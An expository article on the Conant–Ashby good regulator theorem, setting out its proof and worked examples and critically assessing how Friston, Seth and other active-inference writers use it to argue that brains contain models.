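# The Good Regulator Theorem in the free energy principle and management cybernetics

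## What does the Conant–Ashby theorem prove?

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby presented it in a nine-page paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is the part of a system whose actions are meant to keep outcomes steady, such as a control tower or the centre in a cow's brain that holds blood temperature constant. Karl Friston and other neuroscientists link the theorem to the claim that brains have models of the world around them. In Stafford Beer's management cybernetics, it is linked to the claim that managers need models of what they manage. How far the theorem supports either claim depends on what the paper proves, which is much less than its title suggests.

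Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a leading theorist of cybernetics. According to the University of Illinois Archives, he joined the university in 1960 and retired in 1970, and his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) influenced both Conant and Beer. Conant, an information engineer at Illinois, later edited Ashby's papers as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981). Their joint paper is still part of the canon. *Requisite Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield's commentary for the anthology *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, treats present-day complex-systems research as a revival of cybernetics.

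Conant and Ashby had in mind both designers of regulators and people who study the brain. A designer who starts by building a model, for example to regulate the traffic around an airport, may worry that somebody will judge the work useless. A proof that regulation requires a model would remove that worry. Many people had suggested that the brain works by modelling its environment, but as far as Conant and Ashby knew, only as a possibility. With a proof, neurophysiologists could say that the brain must do this modelling and look for it in experiments.

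### The terms of the theorem

The paper opens with a fairly rich picture of regulation, which includes a source of disturbances D and a set G of good outcomes. One of its illustrations is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. D covers the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the light, and G contains the shots that hit. The proof itself needs less:

- S is the set of states of the regulated system, and p(S) gives the probability of each.
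- R is the set of actions open to the regulator, and p(R|S) gives the probability of each action in each state. For the purposes of the proof, a regulator is nothing more than p(R|S).
- Z is the set of outcomes. A function ψ assigns one outcome to every pairing of an action with a state.
- H(Z) is the entropy of the outcomes, −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. It is 0 when the same outcome always occurs and 1 for a fair coin.

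Regulation counts as successful when H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes, is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby considered other criteria, such as whether the outcome falls in G or how far a measured quantity strays on average. They chose entropy because it still works when an observer can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawler's net.

Ashby had already shown, in the law of requisite variety, that a regulator's range of actions limits how much disturbance it can cancel. Suppose that under any fixed action, different states lead to different outcomes. A regulator with two actions can then bring at most two states to the same outcome, and a regulator that holds the outcome constant needs at least as many actions as there are states. In bits, the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), cannot fall below H(S) − H(R). The 1970 theorem concerns how a regulator's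 actions correspond to the states, rather than how many actions it has.

### The proof

According to the theorem, the simplest of the regulators that minimise H(Z) choose their actions by a mapping h from S to R, a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state.

Suppose p(S) and ψ are fixed and a regulator achieves the lowest possible H(Z). Suppose also that in some state s it sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. A designer could shift a little probability from r₁ to r₂ in that state, or from r₂ to r₁. This would change only p(z₁) and p(z₂), raising one by as much as it lowers the other. Entropy falls whenever two probabilities move further apart like this, so the designer could lower H(Z) by making the likelier outcome even likelier. This contradicts the assumption that H(Z) was already as low as possible, so in an optimal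 regulator each state leads to exactly one outcome.

A state may still have several possible actions, provided they all produce that one outcome. We can give one of these actions probability 1 and drop the rest without changing H(Z). Once we do this for every state, p(R|S) contains only ones and zeroes, which gives the mapping h. In the theorem, a regulator is simple if it has no unnecessary randomness, regardless of how complicated the mapping is or how much machinery a device needs to carry it out.

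An August 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, calls the theorem correct but trivial. That seems fair, since its core is a fact about entropy: choosing at random between actions with different effects never makes the outcome more predictable.

### A worked example

Let the disturbance S take the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and let the outcome be (s + r) mod 3, the remainder after dividing s + r by 3. If the regulator always takes action r = 0, the outcome equals the disturbance, so the outcome entropy H(Z) is 1.5 bits.

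With three actions, 0, 1 and 2, the regulator can keep the outcome at 0 by taking action 0 in state 0, action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. H(Z) is then 0 bits. The proof's central step can be illustrated by having this regulator toss a fair coin between actions 0 and 1 whenever the state is 0. Outcome 1 would then occur a quarter of the time, and H(Z) would be 0.81 bits. Biasing the coin so that it selects action 1 only one time in four lowers H(Z) to 0.54 bits, and always taking action 0 in that state returns it to 0.

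Now take away action 2. Eight mappings are left:

| Actions in states 0, 1, 2 | Outcomes | H(Z) in bits | States with the same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 | all |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.81 | 0 and 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 and 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.81 | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.81 | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.81 | 0 and 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
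| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1.5 | all |

The theorem guarantees that no randomising regulator does better than the best mapping, so the minimum outcome entropy is about 0.81 bits. The law of requisite variety only rules out values below 0.5 bits, because the states have 1.5 bits of entropy and a choice between two actions can remove at most 1. Four mappings reach the minimum. Two of them treat states 1 and 2 alike, one treats 0 and 1 alike, and one treats 0 and 2 alike. An observer who took the mapping for a picture of the system would therefore get three different pictures from four equally good regulators.

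These four also produce four different distributions of outcomes, whereas Conant and Ashby assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same one. They assumed this to shorten the proof, but the proof doesn't need it, because the argument about shifting probability deals with one optimal regulator at a time.

### Varying the example

Suppose the outcome depends on the action alone, so that z = r whatever the state. Any constant action is then optimal, since it gives 0 bits of outcome entropy. It is also a mapping, because it assigns exactly one action to each state, so the regulator counts as a "model" of S under the theorem, even though its actions carry no information about S. A regulator that copied S exactly, with r = s every time, would do worse, leaving 1.5 bits of outcome entropy.

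If the original rule is given a fourth action, 3, which has the same effect as action 0 because the remainder is the same, the regulator can toss a coin between 0 and 3 in state 0 without changing the outcome. The outcome still has 0 bits of entropy, so the regulator is optimal, but it is not a mapping. Conant and Ashby concede in their first comment after the proof that some regulators may be just as successful as the simplest one while being "unnecessarily complex", and that those need not be models. The word "every" in their title is therefore too strong. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, where they prove a different theorem about regulators and models.

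The theorem also uses "good" in a weaker sense than the ordinary one, since it judges a regulator only by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). With three actions, the regulator can hold the outcome at 0, 1 or 2, and H(Z) is 0 bits in each case. If 0 stands for aircraft landing safely and 1 for aircraft colliding, a regulator that always produces safe landings scores the same as one that always produces collisions. The set G of good outcomes would distinguish the two, but the proof does not use it. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, lists this among the theorem's limitations, along with its weak notion of a model and its failure to address stability.

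Most real regulators are good in the everyday sense without being optimal. For example, a regulator that chooses one move in a thousand by coin toss but otherwise cancels every disturbance leaves almost no entropy in the outcomes. The theorem applies only at the exact minimum of entropy, and its proof doesn't imply that a regulator close to the minimum is close to being a mapping.

### What the proof leaves out

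The proof takes the conditional distribution p(R|S) as given. It includes no process of learning, building or improvement to explain how a device or an animal came to have that distribution. Conant and Ashby nevertheless write in their discussion that successful regulation implies that somebody built a sufficiently similar model, or that one developed as the regulator improved.

The theorem treats the regulator, R, as a set of actions, with no memory and no internal variable that could stand for the state of the system. It also involves no hidden variables, because the regulator's action depends directly on the system's current state, and no prediction, because no later state enters the problem.

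Conant and Ashby change how the regulator gets information about the system S between their first diagram and their proof. In the diagram, the disturbance D acts on the system and the regulator by separate routes, so the regulator would have to work out from D what the system is doing. The proof conditions the regulator's action on S itself. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that this replaces the original problem with one in which the regulator has perfect information about the system, and that Conant and Ashby do not mention the switch.

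The assumption matters because, with an imperfect sensor, the best regulator need not have the form that the theorem prescribes. In the example, if the regulator has three actions but its sensor shows the true state only nine times in ten and each of the two wrong states one time in twenty, cancelling whatever the sensor shows leaves about 0.57 bits. The regulator's action then varies with the sensor's errors, so it is not a mapping from S. The only mappings from S that this regulator could still carry out are the constant ones, which leave 1.5 bits.

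The proof holds p(S) fixed, which raises a related difficulty for feedback. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance from regulation that responds to an error after it has occurred. In their cow example, nerves in the skin register cold air before the blood cools, whereas the reflex in the brain acts only afterwards. They set out to treat the cause-driven kind, then remark that the theorem applies equally well to both. In a feedback loop that runs over time, however, the regulator's earlier actions help determine which states it meets next, so a change in policy changes p(S). They allow p(S) to drift slowly as the environment changes, with the mapping adjusting as it goes, but this doesn't cover changes that the regulator itself causes.

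### From a mapping to a model

The step from "mapping" to "model" is a matter of definition, and Conant and Ashby were open about how loose the definition is. They went through candidates from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to maps of a subway, found no natural boundary between models and other things, and found almost as many meanings for "isomorphism". They even remarked that an author could make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. The definition they settled on is that a regulator models a system if there is a mapping h such that, for every shared input i,

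ρ(i) = h[σ(i)],

where σ(i) is what the system does on that input and ρ(i) is what the regulator does. The regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

The abstract uses a stronger term, describing any regulator that is maximally successful and simple as "isomorphic with the system being regulated". In mathematics, an isomorphism ordinarily keeps distinct elements distinct and preserves the relations among them. In the example, the regulator with three actions keeps the states distinct, but the optimal regulators with two actions merge two of them, and the regulator with a constant action merges all three. The term "homomorphism" would be safer because a homomorphism may merge states, but it must also preserve structure, and the proof treats S and R as bare sets, with no dynamics or other structure to preserve.

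In a January 2016 post on the blog *Azimuth*, the mathematical physicist John Baez complained that the paper uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and does not state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly. He offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. Ruffini cites Baez's post for the criticisms that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the paper's main claim.

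Wentworth is blunter and calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper Wentworth has seen. If making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from partial information, as it usually does, then Wentworth thinks regulation doesn't require making one. Under the theorem's definition, a regulator that receives s and returns s would count as a model of a system of any complexity. An optimal regulator without needless noise does behave like one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it. But two devices can behave alike and work differently inside, so the regulator may not reconstruct anything.

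Wentworth also worked out premises under which a regulator must have an internal model. The regulator receives one batch of data, stores some of it, and only later receives a second batch that determines which task it faces. Because memory is limited, it stores as little as it can while still maximising expected utility, which replaces minimising entropy as the goal. Suppose the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different probability distributions over S call for different behaviour in at least one of them. The stored information must then be equivalent to the full distribution over S given the first batch, which is a model in a recognisable sense. This result depends on the limit on memory and the variety of tasks, neither of which is in the 1970 proof.

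Conant and Ashby close by claiming that the theorem founds a "theoretical neurology". Hydraulic engineers know what the heart ought to do as a pump and can measure how well it does it, and they think students of the brain can now do the same for modelling. They write that there is no longer any question whether the brain models its environment: "it must." They add the condition that the regulator conform to the qualifications given. For a brain, this would mean minimising the entropy of some specified set of outcomes, exactly and without unnecessary randomness, with the relevant state of the world fully available to it. They offer no evidence that any brain does so. Even a brain that met every condition would only have to produce one definite action for each state of its environment, which a set of fixed reflexes could also do.

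The stronger reading has lasted all the same. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that computation is enough for consciousness, presents the theorem as establishing that every good regulator must contain a model of its system. It accepts that result "entirely" and disputes only whether consciousness follows from it. By contrast, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) separates the theorem from Conant and Ashby's interpretation of it, and judges that the premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

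## How do Friston and active-inference writers use the theorem?

According to Karl Friston's free energy principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference is the accompanying account of perception and action, which treats both as ways of lowering that quantity. Writers in this field usually give the good regulator theorem only a sentence or two. Some note that their results agree with it, some present active inference as a new version of it, and a few use it as a step in an argument. The derivation of the free energy principle doesn't depend on the theorem.

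### The 2013 derivation

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) gives what he calls a heuristic proof. Until then, the usual argument had been that a system that did not minimise free energy could not exist, because the entropy of its sensory states would grow indefinitely. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed it, arguing that any system that exists will appear to minimise free energy, provided it meets two conditions.

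One condition is that the system has a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates its inside statistically from its outside. This gives four kinds of state:

- External states, ψ, lie outside the system.
- Sensory states, s, respond to external states but not to internal ones.
- Active states, a, respond to internal states but not to external ones.
- Internal states, λ, lie inside, and external states reach them only through the blanket.

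The sensory and active states together form the blanket. A cell's surface may be a blanket, since it separates the cell's contents from its surroundings. Friston says a candle flame can't have one because the flow of gas destroys any arrangement of molecules almost at once.

The other condition is ergodicity. In the long run, the share of time that the system spends in each state must settle to a fixed distribution, p(ψ, s, a, λ | m), where m labels the system. Friston accepts that real organisms meet this condition only for a while, since none lasts for ever.

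Random fluctuations would scatter the states of such a system if its average motion did not counteract them. Friston and Ao (2012), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, write this average motion as

f(x) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(x | m).

Here x stands for all the states together, and ∇ ln p points towards more probable states. Γ measures the strength of the fluctuations, and Q is a matrix that adds circulation among equally probable states. The system therefore tends to move towards the states it occupies most often, but by a roundabout route that Friston compares to a winding mountain path.

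Friston can average over external states because they do not act directly on internal and active states. On average, internal and active states move towards combinations of sensory, active and internal states (s, a and λ) that are more probable in the long run. This lowers surprise, −ln p(s, a, λ | m), which is larger for less probable combinations.

Nothing up to this point involves beliefs. Friston introduces them by pairing each internal state with a probability distribution over external states, q(ψ | λ). Variational free energy is then surprise plus a divergence:

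F(s, a, λ) = −ln p(s, a, λ | m) + D<sub>KL</sub>[q(ψ | λ) ‖ p(ψ | s, a, λ, m)].

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln q − ln p when ψ follows q. It measures how far the distribution paired with the internal state departs from the true probabilities of the external states, given everything on the system's side of the boundary. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. Friston argues that if we interpret internal states as encoding beliefs in this way, their motion is a descent on free energy, and they will "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

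A small example shows the two ways of lowering free energy. Suppose an animal's model gives warm surroundings a probability of 0.9 and cold ones 0.1. The animal feels warm eight times in ten in warm surroundings and two times in ten in cold ones. The example counts only the surprise of the sensation, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). If the animal now feels cold, that sensation has probability 0.26, so its surprise is 1.94 bits. If the animal goes on believing that its surroundings are warm with probability 0.9, the divergence adds 0.18 bits and free energy is 2.12. Perception lowers that belief to 0.69, as Bayes' rule requires, which removes the divergence and brings free energy down to 1.94. To get below 1.94, the animal has to change the sensation, for example by moving into the sun. Once it feels warm and has updated its belief again, free energy is 0.43 bits.

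Active-inference writers use the term "generative model" for the joint distribution in this example, which covers both the surroundings and the sensations they cause. In the 2013 derivation, the system's own long-run distribution serves as the generative model.

The last step relates free energy to entropy. An ergodic system spends a share of its time in each state equal to that state's probability, so its surprise, averaged over time, equals the entropy of its sensory, active and internal states. Average free energy is therefore an upper bound on that entropy. Friston concludes that action will appear to limit how widely the system's states disperse, as when an organism maintains its temperature or shape.

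Friston also simulated a "primordial soup" of small subsystems that influence one another at short range, and picked out a cluster with a Markov blanket. He then tested how well the cluster's internal states predicted the motion of 82 subsystems outside it. The predictions for five of them were better than any he obtained after reversing the external motion in time. The cluster fell apart when he stopped the internal, sensory or active subsystems from influencing their neighbours. The simulation supports the claim that internal states can carry information about distant events. It doesn't compare the cluster with better or worse regulators, so it doesn't test the 1970 theorem.

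### Agreement with the theorem

Friston mentions the theorem by name only after the derivation. He describes the result as "exactly consistent with the good regulator theorem", which he paraphrases as "every good regulator is a model of its environment". The derivation does not depend on that sentence. The references for that sentence include a 1947 paper by Ashby but not the 1970 paper, which Friston cites only in his introduction. The paraphrase replaces Conant and Ashby's "that system" with "its environment". In the theorem, the regulated system can be anything whose states help determine the outcome, including parts of the animal's own body.

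Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, use the theorem in much the same way. They argue that a system which keeps its entropy low by reducing uncertainty about the causes of its sensations must have a model of the regularities it expects. They derive this requirement from the free energy principle. They conclude that an organism becomes a model of its environment over its lifetime and over evolution, and call this "entirely consistent with" the theorem. They also use "model" broadly, so that a fish's physiology counts as a model of the water it swims in, whether or not the fish represents the water internally.

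Broberg, Thacker and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness*, suggest that dizziness can outlast its original cause when the brain stops playing down sensory signals it normally ignores during movement. In discussing treatment, they write that people control their actions more effectively the more detailed and accurate their generative model is. They call this consistent with the theorem's premise, which means only that both can be true, but they go further and infer that a good generative model will attune a person to the environment over time.

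The theorem doesn't support the claim that a more detailed model is better. In one version of the worked example, a constant action did better than an exact copy of the state. A more detailed model may well help a dizzy patient, but that claim needs clinical evidence, such as the lowered sensory thresholds that Broberg and colleagues cite.

### Active inference as a new version of the theorem

Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Knowing one's place*, apply the principle to how cells arrange themselves into a body. They simulated eight identical cells that started in the same place. Each had the same model of the signals it should receive at every position in the finished body, and minimising free energy led each cell to its own position.

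They too describe active inference as consistent with the theorem, and they add that the theorem is "endorsed" by the fact that free energy is defined in terms of a probabilistic model of how external states generate sensory ones. This is weak support, because nobody can write down a free energy without first specifying such a model, so anything described in these terms has a model by definition. Conant and Ashby, by contrast, derived their mapping from a condition on the outcomes.

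The same paper makes a better case for a link with the law of requisite variety. Internal states must have at least as many possible values as are needed to specify the correct probabilities of the external states. Otherwise, the divergence never reaches zero. Ashby's law rests on a similar counting argument, but about actions rather than beliefs.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, read active inference as "a new take on" the theorem. They restate it as the claim that one system can effectively control another "if and only if" it is isomorphic to the other's relevant properties. Neither the "if" nor the "only if" follows from the 1970 proof. All eight rules in the two-action example were mappings, but only four were optimal, so being a mapping is not enough for good regulation. Isomorphism is not necessary either, because the optimal rules merged states.

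Ramstead and colleagues also assign the roles differently from the theorem. They treat the generative model as the control system, and the organism and its behaviour as what it controls, whereas in the theorem the actions belong to the regulator. By 2023 Friston was describing generative models themselves as a modern version of the theorem. In this version, any system that successfully controls its environment must be a sufficiently good model of it, but nothing in the theorem's proof corresponds to "sufficiently good".

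### Seth's argument from survival

In the papers above, the theorem could drop out and leave the main argument standing. It has a larger role in the work of the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth (2015), in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, is concerned with predictive processing, the theory that brains predict their sensory signals and use the errors to update their models of what causes them. Its history usually starts with Hermann von Helmholtz, who treated perception as inference. Seth starts from Ashby instead and argues roughly as follows:

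1. To survive, an organism must keep essential variables such as blood pressure and blood sugar within limits.
2. By the law of requisite variety, whatever controls these variables needs enough different responses to cancel the disturbances it meets.
3. By the good regulator theorem, the controller must also instantiate a model of what it controls, which includes both the body and its surroundings.
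4. Perception therefore develops because it serves the control of the body, and building a picture of the world is not its basic purpose.

*The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) points out that variational free energy is in itself only a mathematical measure of dissimilarity, so the free energy principle's biological content has to come from homeostasis, which is Seth's starting point.

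The third step is the weak one, because a set of fixed reflexes can count as a model under the theorem's definition without any prediction or inference. Seth acknowledges much of this. He writes that Conant and Ashby were "attempting to formally show" their result, and he accepts that a controller in a stable environment can satisfy the theorem with a merely implicit model, as a steam engine's Watt governor does. He argues that explicit inference is useful when the same sensation can have many causes and the same cause can produce many sensations. That is a plausible reason for brains to have generative models, but it is a separate argument about ambiguous evidence and doesn't depend on the theorem.

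Other writers assume that agents represent the world through an internal model. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) state this as their "first premise" in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*. Stating it as a premise is more straightforward than citing the theorem for it, since readers can see that it is an assumption.

### From being a model to containing one

Conant and Ashby's title describes a good regulator as being a model of its system, but several recent papers describe it as containing one. Pivovarov (2026) makes the theorem a central basis of *TEVSER*, a theory of how consciousness evolved, and words it as the claim that every good regulator "must contain a model of that system". He gives each of an organism's regulators its own model and calls the complete set the organism's self-representation. From this he builds a hierarchy that rises through attention and learning to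 self-consciousness. He insists that the self-representation exists within the system and is not a description imposed by an observer.

The 1970 definition doesn't offer this, since it concerns only the regulator's behavior, not its internals. Pivovarov's hierarchy may have other merits, but its foundation needs an argument that the theorem doesn't provide.

*From Maps to Metabolism* says that even a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) first says that effective controllers "internally model their environment", but its formal statement a few lines later requires only that the simplest optimal regulator be a homomorphic image of the regulated system. Ruffini criticizes the theorem but still writes that it "underpins" the free energy principle. That may be fair as an account of where the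 ideas came from, but the 2013 derivation doesn't depend on the theorem.

### The two formalisms side by side

| | Good regulator theorem | Free energy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity minimised | Entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) | Free energy, whose average is an upper bound on the entropy of the system's own states |
| Information available | The exact state of the regulated system | Sensory states only |
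| What counts as a model | A rule that assigns one action to each state | A joint distribution over hidden causes and sensations |
| Direction of the mapping | From states to actions | From causes to sensations |
| Where the model comes from | The condition that H(Z) is as low as possible | The definition of free energy |

The theorem and Friston's derivation both involve entropy, but they use it differently. Conant and Ashby compare different regulators of the same system, whereas Friston describes a single system whose long-run distribution, and therefore entropy, is already fixed. His derivation does not show that any other system would have done worse. He conjectures that living things have the Markov blankets with the lowest entropy, but adds that this can't be the whole story, because a petrified stone also has low entropy.

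A typical free-energy system falls outside the theorem because of the difference in available information, just as the regulator in the worked example did because of its imperfect sensor. An animal that moves whenever it feels cold will sometimes move in warm surroundings and sometimes not, however well it regulates its temperature.

The theorem's mapping and a generative model also relate different things. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) defines a generative model as a probabilistic mapping from causes in the environment to their observed consequences. For the animal, this is the information that warm surroundings usually feel warm. Inference runs the mapping backwards, from a cold feeling to a belief about the surroundings. The theorem's mapping goes from surroundings to actions, so it would be a rule for what to do when they are warm or cold. An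 animal could have either this rule or the generative model in full and lack the other entirely.

In 2025, Virgo and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that is closer to Friston's argument. In their version, an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input arrives. They see a resemblance to some later versions of the free energy principle, in which a "synchronisation map" links internal states to external ones. They suggest that the connection might be made formal by counting every state in which the system still exists as good.

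## Does the theorem show that brains contain generative models?

The theorem concerns only a regulator's behaviour, whereas the claim that brains contain generative models is about what happens inside the brain. Philosophers often test the inference from behaviour to internal models on the Watt governor, a mechanical device that steadies the speed of a steam engine. In 1995 Tim van Gelder used it to argue that a system can control something well without computing or representing anything.

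### How the governor works

The engine drives a flywheel, and gears on the flywheel turn a vertical spindle. Two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. The engine then gets less steam and slows down, the arms drop, and the valve opens again. After some back and forth, the speed settles.

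Let ω be the speed of the flywheel and θ the angle of the arms from the vertical. The engine obeys

I dω/dt = k cos θ − G,

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, G is the load on the engine, and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. The speed is steady at the angle θ₀ where k cos θ₀ = G. For small departures Δθ and Δω from that balance,

dΔω/dt = −(k/I) sin θ₀ Δθ.

So when the arms are a little too high, the engine slows in proportion.

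The governor is good only in the everyday sense. Its settled speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so doubling the load lowers the speed by about 29 per cent. A better choice of valve openings would hold the speed constant, so the governor doesn't minimise the entropy of the speed when loads vary. Strictly, the 1970 theorem doesn't cover it, but it is a problem for the looser claim that effective control needs an internal model.

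### A generative model for the governor

The governor can nevertheless be described in the language of active inference. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, treated it as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms and acts to stabilise it. Their generative model has two equations:

θ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, x′ is its rate of change, and z and w are Gaussian noise. The parameter α sets how quickly the hidden state returns to θ₀. If μ is the agent's estimate of x, the free energy is approximately

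F ≈ ½[π<sub>z</sub>(θ − μ)² + π<sub>w</sub>(μ′ + α(μ − θ₀))² − ln(π<sub>z</sub>π<sub>w</sub>)],

where π<sub>z</sub> and π<sub>w</sub> are precisions, the inverses of the two noise variances. The first squared term is the gap between the observed angle and the estimate. The second is the gap between the estimated motion and the motion that the model predicts. Perception lowers F by changing μ, and action lowers it by changing θ. If a is the action and κ the rate at which it adjusts, then

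da/dt = −κ (∂θ/∂a) π<sub>z</sub>(θ − μ).

Baltieri and colleagues needed two assumptions to get from here to the engine. They took α to be very large, so that the estimate μ moves to θ₀ almost at once. They also set κ to 1, π<sub>z</sub> to k/I and ∂θ/∂a to sin θ₀. The result is

da/dt = −(k/I) sin θ₀ (θ − θ₀),

which is the linearised engine equation, with the action playing the part of the engine's speed.

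This result is weaker than it may sound. They chose the constants to make the two equations match, and other constants would have given any other linear negative feedback. The assumption about α also removes perception from the account, since the estimate stays at θ₀ however the arms move. They also note that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

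Baltieri and colleagues conclude that generative models in general are best understood as tools for an observer, and that treating them as structures a brain uses is misleading. They argue that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be "a category mistake", because the noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and the large α is an observer's assumption. They compare the model to Coulomb's law, which describes the force between two electrons although neither electron calculates its distance from the other. They still value active inference as mathematics that connects cybernetics, control theory and neuroscience.

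The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff makes a similar argument, that the brain performs inference only in an idealised description. Friston replies in *The Physics of ‘As If’*. He accepts the phrase "as if" but takes it to mean an exact mathematical equivalence at a suitable scale. For example, an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and at that scale the description involves no approximation. But an exact equivalence doesn't show that the brain really performs inference. The governor's free-energy equation also matches its linearised engine equation exactly, once the constants are in place, and nobody concludes from this that the governor contains beliefs.

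### Being a model and having one

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, distinguish between being a model and having one. The governor is a model of its environment for an external observer, because the angle of its arms corresponds to the engine's speed. A system has a model if it implements one and uses it for inference. They think brains are better described as having models, and suggest that this may matter for imagination, voluntary action and thinking about what might have been.

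They also propose a test, under which scientists have reason to say that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions they wouldn't otherwise have made. The governor fails the test because Newtonian mechanics already predicts everything it does. The test is much stricter than the 1970 definition, under which even a regulator with one constant action can count as a model. Seth and colleagues add that the distinction is a matter of degree, which seems right because a theory that posits a model may yield one modest prediction or many.

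Each angle of the governor's arms corresponds to a single engine speed, so its input isn't ambiguous. In Seth's earlier argument, ambiguous sensations are what favour an explicit model over an implicit one. But a person who feels cold may be in a cold room or at the start of a fever, and the two call for different responses.

Ambiguity alone doesn't make inference necessary, though. In the earlier example with an unreliable sensor, the regulator followed a fixed rule of cancelling whatever the sensor showed. Whenever a regulator must act once on a single reading, some fixed rule from readings to actions does at least as well as any other policy. An explicit model becomes more useful when an animal has to combine evidence over time or use the same knowledge for many purposes.

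### The enactive reply

In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston argue that the brain's internal states encode the recognition density, the distribution over external states written as q in the previous section, and not the generative model. They describe the generative model as "enacted", meaning that it exists only in the pattern of adaptive behaviour that keeps an organism in its usual states.

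Ramstead and colleagues disagree with philosophers who regard the generative model as something like a map in the brain. Such a map would resemble the environment in structure and guide action. The organism could consult it offline, for example when planning, and could discover that it was wrong. Ramstead and colleagues concede that internal states may have these properties, but attribute them to the recognition density.

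If they are right, the free energy principle alone gives no reason to expect a generative model inside the brain. But they also say that organisms use the generative model to select actions, and that it "does all the heavy lifting" in exchanges with the environment. This is a problem for their position, because a pattern in behaviour can't produce that behaviour. Something in the organism has to select the actions, so they still face the question they set out to avoid, of whether it has the structure of a generative model.

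### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Control theory has a related but stricter result than the 1970 theorem, called the internal model principle. In its classical form, for linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them, such as an oscillator for sine-wave disturbances. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) find some assumptions of a more abstract version hard to justify, and point out that the "model" in that version is a map in an outside observer's description.

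Virgo and colleagues need fewer assumptions. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that interact in steps. The agent's state x determines its action. The environment, in state y, then moves to a new state and returns a sensor value, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses a good set G of joint states (x, y), which may concern the environment, the agent's own body or both.

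A regulating set R is a non-empty set of joint states that lies within G and that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. The belief map then assigns to each agent state the environment states that occur with it in R:

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

A room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when the room warms to 22 degrees and on when it cools to 19. If the good set is 19 to 22 degrees, one regulating set pairs "on" with 19, 20 and 21 degrees and "off" with 20, 21 and 22. An observer can therefore say that when the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and when it is off, between 20 and 22.

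These beliefs also update sensibly. Suppose the heater is on and the sensor signals that the room has reached 22 degrees. A perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 22. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the belief that the temperature is between 20 and 22. This belief is less precise but still correct, and the definition allows an agent to forget information this way.

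According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which its goal is always met. Most of the proof translates a condition on the machines' states into a condition on the agent's beliefs. If the machines never leave R, then whenever the environment's state is one the agent considers possible, the environment's next state will be one the agent considers possible next.

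So the theorem covers every good regulator, but it requires a regulator to contain very little. The thermostat stores a single bit, on or off. The model also includes the rule that heating warms the room by one degree a minute, but that rule comes from the observer's description of the room. The beliefs are also only sets of possibilities, while a generative model assigns probabilities.

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how trivial the model can be. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always the whole regulating set and never changes, however complicated the movements of the door and the people around it. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue in a way that reflects real knowledge of the case. Both satisfy the theorem, so we can't infer from a brain satisfying it which of the two the brain resembles. The result also doesn't transfer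 directly to active inference. Virgo and colleagues say they don't know whether it relates precisely to the free energy principle.

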